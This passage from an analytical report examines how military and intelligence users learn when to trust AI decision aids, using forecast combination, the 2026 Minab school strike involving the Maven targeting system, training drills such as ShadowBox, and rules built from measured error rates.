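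The soldiers' comments show what users can learn about a tool without finding out whether their judgments were right. The tool labelled names of people and places in the articles, and sometimes labelled a person as a place. Three soldiers noticed such errors, which were visible on the screen, and stopped using the labels to find relevant articles. Users liked the automatic summaries best, although in tests with other settings the language model had added too much outside knowledge to them. Users can spot such additions only by checking the original article, which the summary is meant to save them from reading.

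### From one's own forecasts to the aid's

People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave in to a bad assistant mostly when they were unsure, so a well-calibrated analyst, who knows how unsure to be, has an advantage in using an aid. But even a perfectly calibrated analyst may not know how much weight to give the aid.

Suppose an attack seemed as likely as not before anyone looked at the evidence. The analyst now forecasts a 70 percent chance of attack and the aid forecasts 90 percent, and both are perfectly calibrated. If one forecast is based on all the evidence behind the other and more, that forecast is the right answer. If the two are based on independent evidence, their odds multiply (7/3 × 9/1 = 21 to 1), and the right answer is about 95 percent, higher than either forecast. To choose between these answers, the analyst has to know what evidence the aid used or how often attacks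 followed such disagreements in the past.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show how to calculate the weight from past results. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the weight on the disagreement. The weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)².

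In the example, λ is 0 if attacks follow 70 percent of such disagreements, 1 if they follow 90 percent, and about 1.3 if they follow 95 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues tested a version of this method on 4,974 questions, combining language models' forecasts with those from markets, crowds and statistics. After calibration, the best model alone had a Brier score 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts, but adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.4 percent (95 percent interval 1.8 to 4.9). An aid that is usually less accurate than the analyst can therefore still deserve some weight, although an analyst who considered only which of the two was more accurate would ignore it.

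The models added about half as much when they saw the existing forecast first. This suggests that analysts should get the aid's view before showing it their own draft, although the experiment did not involve analysts.

The method needs a record of resolved questions, and Tiwari and colleagues leave the existing forecast unchanged until they have at least 150. The Canadian analysts each produced about 15 scorable forecasts a year, so one analyst would need about ten years to reach that number. If someone recorded the aid's forecast alongside the analyst's each time, the whole division would need about eight months, plus the wait for the last questions to resolve.

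A new version of the aid would disrupt this plan. A staff can retest planning software on old problems, but a language model's training data may include the outcomes of old forecasting questions. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used only questions from at least 31 days after each model's knowledge cutoff. Few such questions have known answers when a model is released, so the division might still be collecting its 150 when the next version arrives.

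## Targeting in the 2026 Iran war: what users learn after a real strike

An intelligence analyst may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right, but the damage from a bomb is visible almost at once. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and American commanders chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI aid made by the software company Palantir. They could soon tell whether a strike had destroyed its target, but finding out whether they had chosen the right building was much harder. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation.

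### What Maven does, and where a person decides

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By the Iran war, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it, including the direction and the munitions. From late 2024 the system included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

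Commanders could select a target and then the forces to attack it by clicking on a screen, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They could therefore accept or override the aid at several points, including when they confirmed a target, chose from the ranked list or approved the plan of attack. Human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but no public account gives how long each review took or the share of targets they rejected.

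*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and divided 1,000 targets among themselves, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target.

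The staff for Iran may have been much larger, and targets were not necessarily reviewed as quickly as they were struck. Planners presumably chose many of the buildings struck on the first day well before the war. Haste therefore better explains mistakes about a missile launcher that appears during the fighting than mistakes about a school that had stood in the same place for years.

Users can learn some of Maven's weaknesses. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that snow, dense foliage and decoys make Maven's image recognition worse, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. An officer can see snow or foliage in an image and check more carefully. But these cues would not have helped in Minab, where the difficulty was knowing who used the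 building.

### What a damage report can show

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, which US military doctrine divides into three stages. The last column of the table shows what they would probably find if the target was a school that the military had mistaken for part of a naval base.

| Stage | Question | Usual timing | Likely finding for a school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
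| Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and how much did it destroy? | Hours to days | Building destroyed |
| Functional damage | Can the target still do its military job? | Days or longer | No military activity |
| Target system | How much weaker is the enemy's wider system? | Weeks or longer | No measurable change from one building |

The first two findings look just like the results of a successful strike on a naval building. Analysts assess damage against the target's description in the military's files. If nothing leads them to question that description, they can finish without noticing that it was wrong.

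A report that a target was destroyed is evidence that it was the right target only if right targets are more likely than wrong ones to be reported destroyed. If weapons destroy 90 percent of the buildings they are aimed at, whoever is inside, the report is not evidence of whether the target was chosen correctly.

Other signs are more informative, but mostly when they confirm the choice. Suppose officers are 95 percent sure that a building holds ammunition. When a missile hits, 30 percent of real ammunition stores produce a second, larger explosion, but only 1 percent of other buildings do. Seeing that explosion raises the officers' probability to 99.8 percent, while not seeing it lowers the probability only to 93 percent, so they would have little reason to doubt their choice after most mistaken strikes.

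Klare says Maven can also read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This gives users fast feedback on misses, because a target that survives can go back on the list. But a destroyed school would drop off the list just as a destroyed headquarters would.

The third stage depends on the course of the war. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Anyone who judged the aid by the number of targets destroyed would have made the same mistake.

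### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. Air Force Times reports that satellite images show a wall went up between them between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media. A Tomahawk cruise missile struck it at around 10:45 a.m. O'Connor counts 156 civilians dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

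Old intelligence is the best-supported explanation. An early military assessment found that the United States had relied on outdated targeting data, and satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that analysts had been unable to update all their information before the attack.

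The military may also have had the right information in its own files and not used it. The New Arab describes ignored warnings, and The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

The role of AI is harder to establish. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and satellite images. But in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime". Former military officials told Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The later account probably deserves more weight because investigators had months to interview people and examine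 documents, but it is still a second-hand summary of findings that nobody outside the government can check.

According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company generally maintains that armed forces decide how to use its targeting tools, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use of Claude had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

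These statements could all be true. Suppose an old database entry described the school as part of the base, Maven copied the entry onto a ranked list, and an officer approved it without checking further. The data would be wrong, the software would have worked as designed, and the officer would have made the final decision but relied too much on the aid. In a similar account of the preliminary assessment, Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role unclear.

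Officers working from that old entry without Maven might not have checked it, so we don't know that AI caused the strike. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

What users should learn also depends on which explanation is correct. If the database was the main problem, officers should check the age of an entry whether or not an AI aid is involved. If they missed a note, the approval screen should probably display such notes. If they gave a target less scrutiny because Maven had ranked it highly, they should rely on the ranking less. An officer could not work out which lesson applies just by seeing the destroyed school.

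### What the users could have learned, and when

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. A CNN source quoted by The New Arab said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened, because the information was obviously old. An officer who approved targets that morning could therefore have learned within a week that at least one entry on the list was badly out of date.

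Finding out why nobody had caught the error took longer. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. It also reported that a formal investigation would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. People briefed on the case told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know why anyone had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would say publicly only that "we're still investigating".

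The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Yet by early July the Pentagon had not requested a further review of the intelligence, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also reports. That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released them.

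By 8 April, American forces had struck 13,000 targets. Even if the findings reached the officers who used Maven as soon as Central Command received them, most of that period's decisions had already been made. Any lesson about how users relied on Claude's output also might not apply to its successor, because the government barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited other AI companies to replace it.

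The Pentagon may have taught its own staff more than it told the public. In the first week of March, commanders could have ordered a recheck of every old entry, which would have given staff useful feedback. No published account mentions such an order, but an internal wartime order might well stay secret.

Users can also draw too broad a lesson from one terrible case. After the Patriot shootdowns, commanders restricted the whole system, including the missile defence it did well. Officers who remember Minab might start rejecting good recommendations near any school, or check schools carefully and overlook clinics and markets.

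The mistake at Minab was also unusually easy to discover, because families were looking for their children, journalists could compare satellite images, and the school had a public website. If a missile hits an empty warehouse that the military has mistaken for a weapons store, perhaps nobody complains. Suppose 2 percent of 13,000 targets were mistakes and one mistake in ten was discovered. Users would hear of 26 mistakes instead of 260, and the aid would seem wrong once in 500 cases instead of once in 50. The 26 would mostly be the deadliest mistakes, which need not resemble the rest.

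### Could operational logs become training cases?

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. The military does not always know which strikes involved AI, so records of real operations may be hard to use for teaching this skill, even though no exercise is as realistic as a war.

In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military sent his family a letter of condolence almost a year later. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation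 had found no indication that it had. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

That may mean only that nobody had matched two lists, since Maven could have stored every recommendation and click. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. If investigators don't connect a death to a recommendation, trainers can't use the case to teach anything about the aid.

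The official verdict on a strike can also be wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Trainers who followed the official verdict would record the strike as a success for both the aid and the commander. If Barakat's account is true, officers trained on that record would learn to repeat the mistake.

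An operational log should record everything a training centre would log, plus the age of the data behind each recommendation and the material the officer opened before deciding. Stanley says that users can now go from finding a target to acting on it within one system, which should make automatic logging fairly easy. Someone would still have to establish later what the target was. Investigating only the strikes that draw complaints would fill the training file with notorious errors, so the military should also investigate a random sample. If 2 percent of targets were mistakes, a sample of 500 would contain about ten mistakes. The sample should include recommendations that officers rejected, to correct the one-sided feedback they normally get. Those cases may be easier to settle, because investigators can still observe a building that nobody bombed.

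Trainers could then show new officers the original screens and ask for a decision before revealing the outcome. Minab would be a poor test because most officers would recognise it. Trainers could instead place less famous mistakes among many ordinary targets to see whether trainees notice an old date or open an attached note without being warned that the case is special.

The military could also use the logs to test safeguards. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The military could run that check on the February target list and count how many known errors it catches and how many valid targets it flags. If it flagged 50 valid targets for every mistake, officers might soon dismiss its warnings, but a few hundred extra checks would be worth doing to find a school before a planned campaign.

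Officers have reason to dislike such a system, because a log that shows who ignored a warning could end a career or support a prosecution. People who fear that may write down as little as possible. Military aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones. Secrecy is another obstacle, since the images and intercepts used to identify a target often come from sources that most trainees are not cleared to see. Trainers could remove some of that material, but they would have to keep whatever might have revealed the mistake, and at Minab much of that was public.

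## Training feedback built on purpose, and the case for measured error rates instead

Trainers who have a file of solved cases, from exercises or from real strikes, can use it in two ways. They can show users the cases one after another, with the answers, until the users learn when to doubt the aid. Or they can count the aid's errors in the file and write rules for when to check its advice, so that much less depends on anyone's judgment.

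### Watching the odds play out

Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments where ordinary experience is wicked. Their main evidence is that people handle probabilities much better when they can watch the outcomes occur. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) used seven well-known problems that people usually get wrong. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors after the host has opened a losing one. Participants answered with and without a simulation that produced outcomes one at a time, and even those who knew little statistics gave accurate answers after using it. The same happened in a second experiment, where people used a regression (an estimate of how one quantity varies with another) to make investment decisions. In the working-paper version, *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, Soyer notes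 that people are very good at keeping track of how often things happen when they see them one after another.

Schulze and Hertwig (2022), in *Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences*, took a similar approach with 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11. Half of each group read problems stated in probabilities. For the other half, an experimenter drew cards one by one from a deck with the same proportions. In two problems, participants had to work out a probability from new evidence. The other two tested whether they recognised that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

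| | Written description | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, new evidence | 18 | 79 |
| Adults, two things together | 48 | 95 |
| Children, new evidence | 3 | 53 |
| Children, two things together | 19 | 84 |

Children who saw the cards did better than adults who read the description. But the cards stayed on the table, sorted into groups, and participants who saw them answered in frequencies instead of probabilities, so some of the gain probably came from being able to count the cards. Health researchers have had less success with slide shows in which, say, 10 percent of the people pictured have a disease. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a review of this and related work, reached the conclusion in its title.

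Facts about an AI aid often have the same form as these problems. Suppose an aid recognises 90 percent of hostile aircraft and mislabels 5 percent of friendly ones as hostile, and that 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile. The aid labels 18 of those 20 correctly, but it also labels 49 of the 980 friendly aircraft as hostile, so only 27 percent of its hostile labels are right. A crew that reads the two test results could easily assume that a hostile label is about 90 percent reliable, a mistake crews are much less likely to make if they watch 67 hostile labels come up and see that 49 of the aircraft were friendly.

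According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, people's experience of a risk is especially misleading when the risk is rare, delayed and noisy, and when they get no feedback on events that did not occur. All of this can apply to an aid's errors. A simulation can show a crew in ten minutes the errors it would otherwise meet over months, but somebody has to know the error rate before building it.

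### Comparing choices with an expert panel's

Some decisions, such as the choice between two plans, have no correct answer to simulate, so trainers can use the judgment of experienced people instead. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method for this in 2008 to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes. The method was later called ShadowBox.

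Klein and Borders (2016) describe the procedure in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. The trainee works through a scenario that stops at several decision points, each with about three to six options to rank. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to seek. The trainee writes down reasons for the ranking, then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed. If the experts could not agree, the trainee also sees the minority view. The experts record their rankings and reasons once, in advance, so any number of people can train without an expert in the room.

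Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire officers, who completed four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. The published test statistic implies a very large difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, though Hintze did not adjust for how well each group performed at the start.

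The military versions taught troops to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. Three hours of training on paper raised the scores of 59 Marines by 28 percent compared with a control group. After an hour of training on a tablet, 30 soldiers scored 21 percent higher. ShadowBox's *Case Studies*, a summary by the company that sells the method, describes this as an improvement over the course of the training, so part of it may come from getting used to the format. Klein and Borders both worked for companies that develop ShadowBox, so independent trials would be stronger evidence.

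All these scores measure agreement with experts. Trainees who agree more with experts have probably learned something about dealing with civilians, but the studies did not score how they treated any civilians. None of the trainees was using an AI aid. To score trainees on when to rely on an aid, the expert panel would need to know both the job and the mistakes the aid makes, and when an aid is new, there may be no experts who know both.

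Experts can also share the aid's mistakes. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the experts, looking at the same screen, make six of the same mistakes and no others. Trainees would learn from the experts that the aid is wrong four times in 100. A trainee who matched the experts perfectly would get full marks and still accept six of the aid's ten errors. Trainers can check for this by including some cases with known answers and scoring the experts on them first.

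### A reliance drill, step by step

Where cases do have known answers, trainers can combine simulated experience and ShadowBox with researchers' methods for measuring reliance. A drill might run as follows.

1. Trainers choose past cases whose answers they know from a source other than the aid. They run the current version of the aid on the original data.
2. The trainee sees what a user would have seen at the time, decides without the aid and records how sure they are.
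3. The aid's recommendation appears in the same form as in operations.
4. The trainee accepts it, overrides it or asks for a check. Checking uses up time, as it would in operations.
5. The correct answer appears at once, whatever the trainee decided. The trainee sees whether the aid was right and whether their own first answer was.
6. After about 50 cases, the trainee sees their results for each type of situation. For the hardest cases, they also compare their reasons with those of experienced users.

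Recording the first answer serves the same purpose as in the reliance experiments. Trainees also learn whether the advice they rejected was right, which users in the field rarely find out.

If an aid is wrong 5 percent of the time, a trainee who works through one case a minute will see only three errors in an hour, so trainers will be tempted to add more. The extra errors help trainees find the cues that signal a mistake, but they also make those cues seem more reliable than they are. Suppose that 60 percent of the aid's errors, and 10 percent of its correct recommendations, involve aircraft at long range. If half of the drill's cases are errors, the aid is wrong on 86 percent of long-range aircraft, and trainees learn to override it on them. In operations, where 5 percent of cases are errors, the aid is wrong on only 24 percent of long-range aircraft. The right response is then usually to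 check, and a trainee who overrides every time will reject about three correct recommendations for each error caught.

Trainers can deal with this by splitting the drill in two. Trainees would first spend an hour on a set with many errors to learn the cues. Trainers would then clearly announce the change and run a longer session with the normal mix, where trainees would learn how rarely the aid fails and practice staying alert when it is nearly always right.

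The drill is an unproven design. The evidence for its parts is mostly indirect, though the language-model experiment that assigned feedback at random supports giving the verdict immediately. A trial would be fairly cheap. Trainers could give half of a group the drill and the other half the same cases without answers, then test everyone a month later on new cases with the normal share of errors.

### Cheap repetition

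Officers already practise decisions cheaply through tactical decision games, short scenarios that end in a problem for one person or a small group to solve. The *Marine Corps Gazette* has printed these games, invited readers to send in solutions and published the best ones a month later. An instructor could adapt the games for practice with an AI aid by adding a recommendation from the aid to each scenario, making it sound in some games and flawed in others.

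The games work best when a skilled leader questions players about their reasons. Klein and Borders believe that games led this way teach better than ShadowBox, but they have no data on this. They have also seen mediocre leaders get disappointing results. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* adds that instructors can handle only so many trainees and may be biased, that there are too few different scenarios, and that a game usually stops after one decision.

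The article proposes a platform on which a junior officer could play alone through several rounds of decisions. One language model would play the enemy, with only the information an enemy would have. Another would act as referee, track the true state of the battle and control what each side learns. Afterwards, the officer would get personal feedback based on doctrine.

Because the referee tracks every simulated unit, such a platform could instantly check an aid's factual claims, such as a claim that a bridge is undefended. Its verdicts on tactics would be less trustworthy, because the referee can make things up or misapply doctrine. If the referee and the aid are similar models, they may also make the same mistakes, and the platform would then teach trainees to accept those mistakes. The article recommends human review, logs and checks against official documents. For training in reliance,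 instructors should also write the flaws into the scenarios, so that no model has to find them.

The article cites an argument that repeated decisions in wargames give officers confidence and a bias towards action, and it treats this as a benefit. When officers are learning when to rely on AI aids, these effects help only if their decisions also improve. A platform should therefore report how often an officer was right at each level of confidence, as weather forecasters can check for their own forecasts.

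### Measuring the aid instead

The alternative to having users develop a feel for the aid's mistakes is to measure them. Testers run the aid on many cases with known answers and count its errors in each type of situation that a user can recognise beforehand. Commanders then decide which situations require a check.

Kahneman and Klein give good reasons to expect rules to do better than intuition here. In their analysis, algorithms clearly beat people under two opposite conditions. One is when cues are very weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently. The other is when cues are very good, because people occasionally stop paying attention, even though both they and algorithms are nearly perfect. Users of a good aid may face both problems, because its errors are hard to predict and it is usually right.

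One of their examples resembles the task of someone using an AI aid. Loan officers used to judge which borrowers would default, which is difficult partly because few do. The user of an AI aid likewise has to pick out its mistakes in advance, and they are also a small minority. Algorithms have largely replaced the loan officers, and lending decisions have become faster, cheaper and fairer.

Consistency alone can make judgments more accurate. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's policy the same way every time. Software could model an experienced crew's overrides in the same way, and the model might do better than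 the crew.

The following table shows what testers might find for an invented identification aid.

| Situation | Cases tested | Errors | Error rate | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short range, transponder reply | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | Accept |
| Short range, no reply | 600 | 18 | 3% | Check |
| Long range, no reply | 300 | 45 | 15% | Check |
| Anything else | 0 | – | Unknown | Check |

Checking is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the harm of an error exceeds the burden of a check. If the harm of accepting a wrong label is 50 times the burden of a check, and checks catch every error, users should check wherever the error rate is above 2 percent. In this test, users following the rule would check 900 of the 4,900 recommendations (18 percent) and catch 63 of the 67 errors (94 percent).

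Trained judgment has trouble competing with this. Suppose an expert picks 100 of the 300 long-range cases to check, and these include 40 of the 45 errors. That impressive selection saves 200 checks, but missing five errors is as bad as doing 250 extra checks, so checking all 300 would have been better.

But a crew that has only seconds to act, or has lost contact with the air-traffic centre, cannot make the checks the rule requires. The crew still knows from the table that 85 percent of labels at long range are right, but only skill can help it pick out the wrong ones.

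Telling users the error rates should have some effect, because the online workers who predicted speed-dating results relied on a model largely according to its stated accuracy. But people may accept such statements too easily. West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate. Publishers of the rates therefore have to say which version was tested and under what conditions. They should also state the rates in the form users need, such as "15 of 100 labels at long range are wrong", so that users don't have to work this out from the aid's detection rates.

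### What a rule needs, and who watches it

A rule for checking an aid is a simple algorithm, and Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building one. The designers must be confident that they have included the right variables. They need a reliable measure of the correct answer and a body of similar cases. The benefit must justify the cost, and conditions must be unlikely to change enough to make the rule obsolete.

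Aircraft identification can meet the first four, at least in peacetime. Testers know which aircraft they flew and can fly many of them. A whole plan has no correct answer to measure against, so testers can establish error rates only for a plan's details, such as travel times.

In war, the fifth condition may fail for any aid. Kahneman and Klein therefore insist that people supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, monitoring its performance and any relevant changes in its environment. They warn that this is difficult because people become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. A user who follows a table all day may become like the Patriot operators whose rote training Hawley criticised, able to carry out the procedure but not to notice when it no longer fits the situation.

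This supervision should not depend entirely on the users' alertness. A unit can also check a random sample of the recommendations that its rule says to accept. In the top row of the table, checking 5 percent would mean 200 checks for every 4,000 recommendations. At the tested error rate, those checks would usually find no errors. If the enemy learned to fake transponder replies and the error rate rose to 5 percent, the same number of checks would find about ten. Checking some of these recommendations also matters because an enemy who discovers which ones a unit never checks has good reason to aim its deceptions there.

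### When the next war differs from the file

Both approaches depend on past cases. Sorting errors by situation protects users against one kind of change, a different mix of cases. The invented aid was wrong in 1.4 percent of the test cases overall. Suppose that in a war, only 20 percent of aircraft belong in the top row, 30 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The overall error rate would be 8.4 percent, six times as high, even though the aid's error rate in each situation had not changed. Users who had learned only the overall rate would trust the aid far too much, while the rule by situation would still be right. But it would require checks on 80 percent of recommendations, and the unit might not have enough people to do them.

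Sorting does not help if the error rates within the rows change. Unrepresentative tests produced the misleading prewar figure for the Sparrow missile, and an enemy with new decoys could make an AI aid's measured error rates just as misleading. Trainees who learned from old cases would be no better off, because they would look for the old signs of error.

The file is also selective because it mostly records mistakes that came to light, as with real strikes. A drill and a table made from the same file have the same gaps, so their agreement is little evidence that either is accurate.

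Units can reduce these problems by adding cases designed to defeat the aid. A team playing the enemy could try decoys, false signals and unusual flight paths. Testers could measure how the aid performs against them while trainers add them to the drill. The file would gain only the cases the team can think of, but that is better than waiting for the enemy to supply them.

The approaches differ in how quickly they can be updated for a new type of error. Once somebody has found the error and can say how to recognise it, a commander can add a row to the table and send it to every unit the same day. Retraining takes longer, and people forget, as the Navy's bomber pilots did within weeks. But someone first has to notice that something is wrong, and Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unusual case as one of the signs of real expertise.

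### Using both

The most sensible approach is to use rules for the situations that testers have measured and train people for the rest. Testing can establish how often the aid fails at long range more accurately than users can judge it, so they would not need to develop a feel for that. They would need to recognise when a case fits none of the measured situations, or when a check keeps giving surprising results. A drill can teach this by including unfamiliar cases without warning and giving trainees credit for noticing them. Trainees can learn to stop and ask when they meet such a case, though it would be unreasonable to expect them to get every one right.

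Measured error rates can also be used to build a simulation. Hogarth and Soyer (2015), in *Communicating forecasts*, propose that forecasters give decision makers a simulation that lets them experience how often each outcome occurs, instead of just a probability distribution. Before each deployment, a crew could spend ten minutes watching a few hundred of the aid's recommendations, each shown with the correct answer, in the mix of cases that intelligence officers expect. After a software update, testers would replace the error rates in the simulation and the crew would watch it again.

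Experienced users can improve the table in return. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. An armed force could interview the operators whose overrides are most often right, then test the cues they describe on the whole file. Cues that predict the aid's errors would become new rows, and trainers would know to discourage hunches based on the others.

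Trainers can also use the drill to decide how much freedom to give users. They can score the same cases three times, once as if the user had accepted all of the aid's output, once as if the user had followed the rule, and once using the user's real decisions. If users do better than the rule in some situation, over enough cases to rule out luck, commanders can let them deviate from it in that situation. Otherwise, even experienced users should follow the rule. Users should remain free to order extra checks, because an unnecessary check usually takes little time or effort, but overriding the aid without a check should require more evidence.

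For whole plans, the combination has to be looser. Rules can require a staff to verify every distance, unit name and weapon in an AI aid's draft. ShadowBox can show officers how experienced planners reason when choosing between plans. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. A staff could do this with the aid's plan before accepting it. The premortem gives people who doubt a polished plan a reason to say so, though it does not measure whether the aid is reliable.
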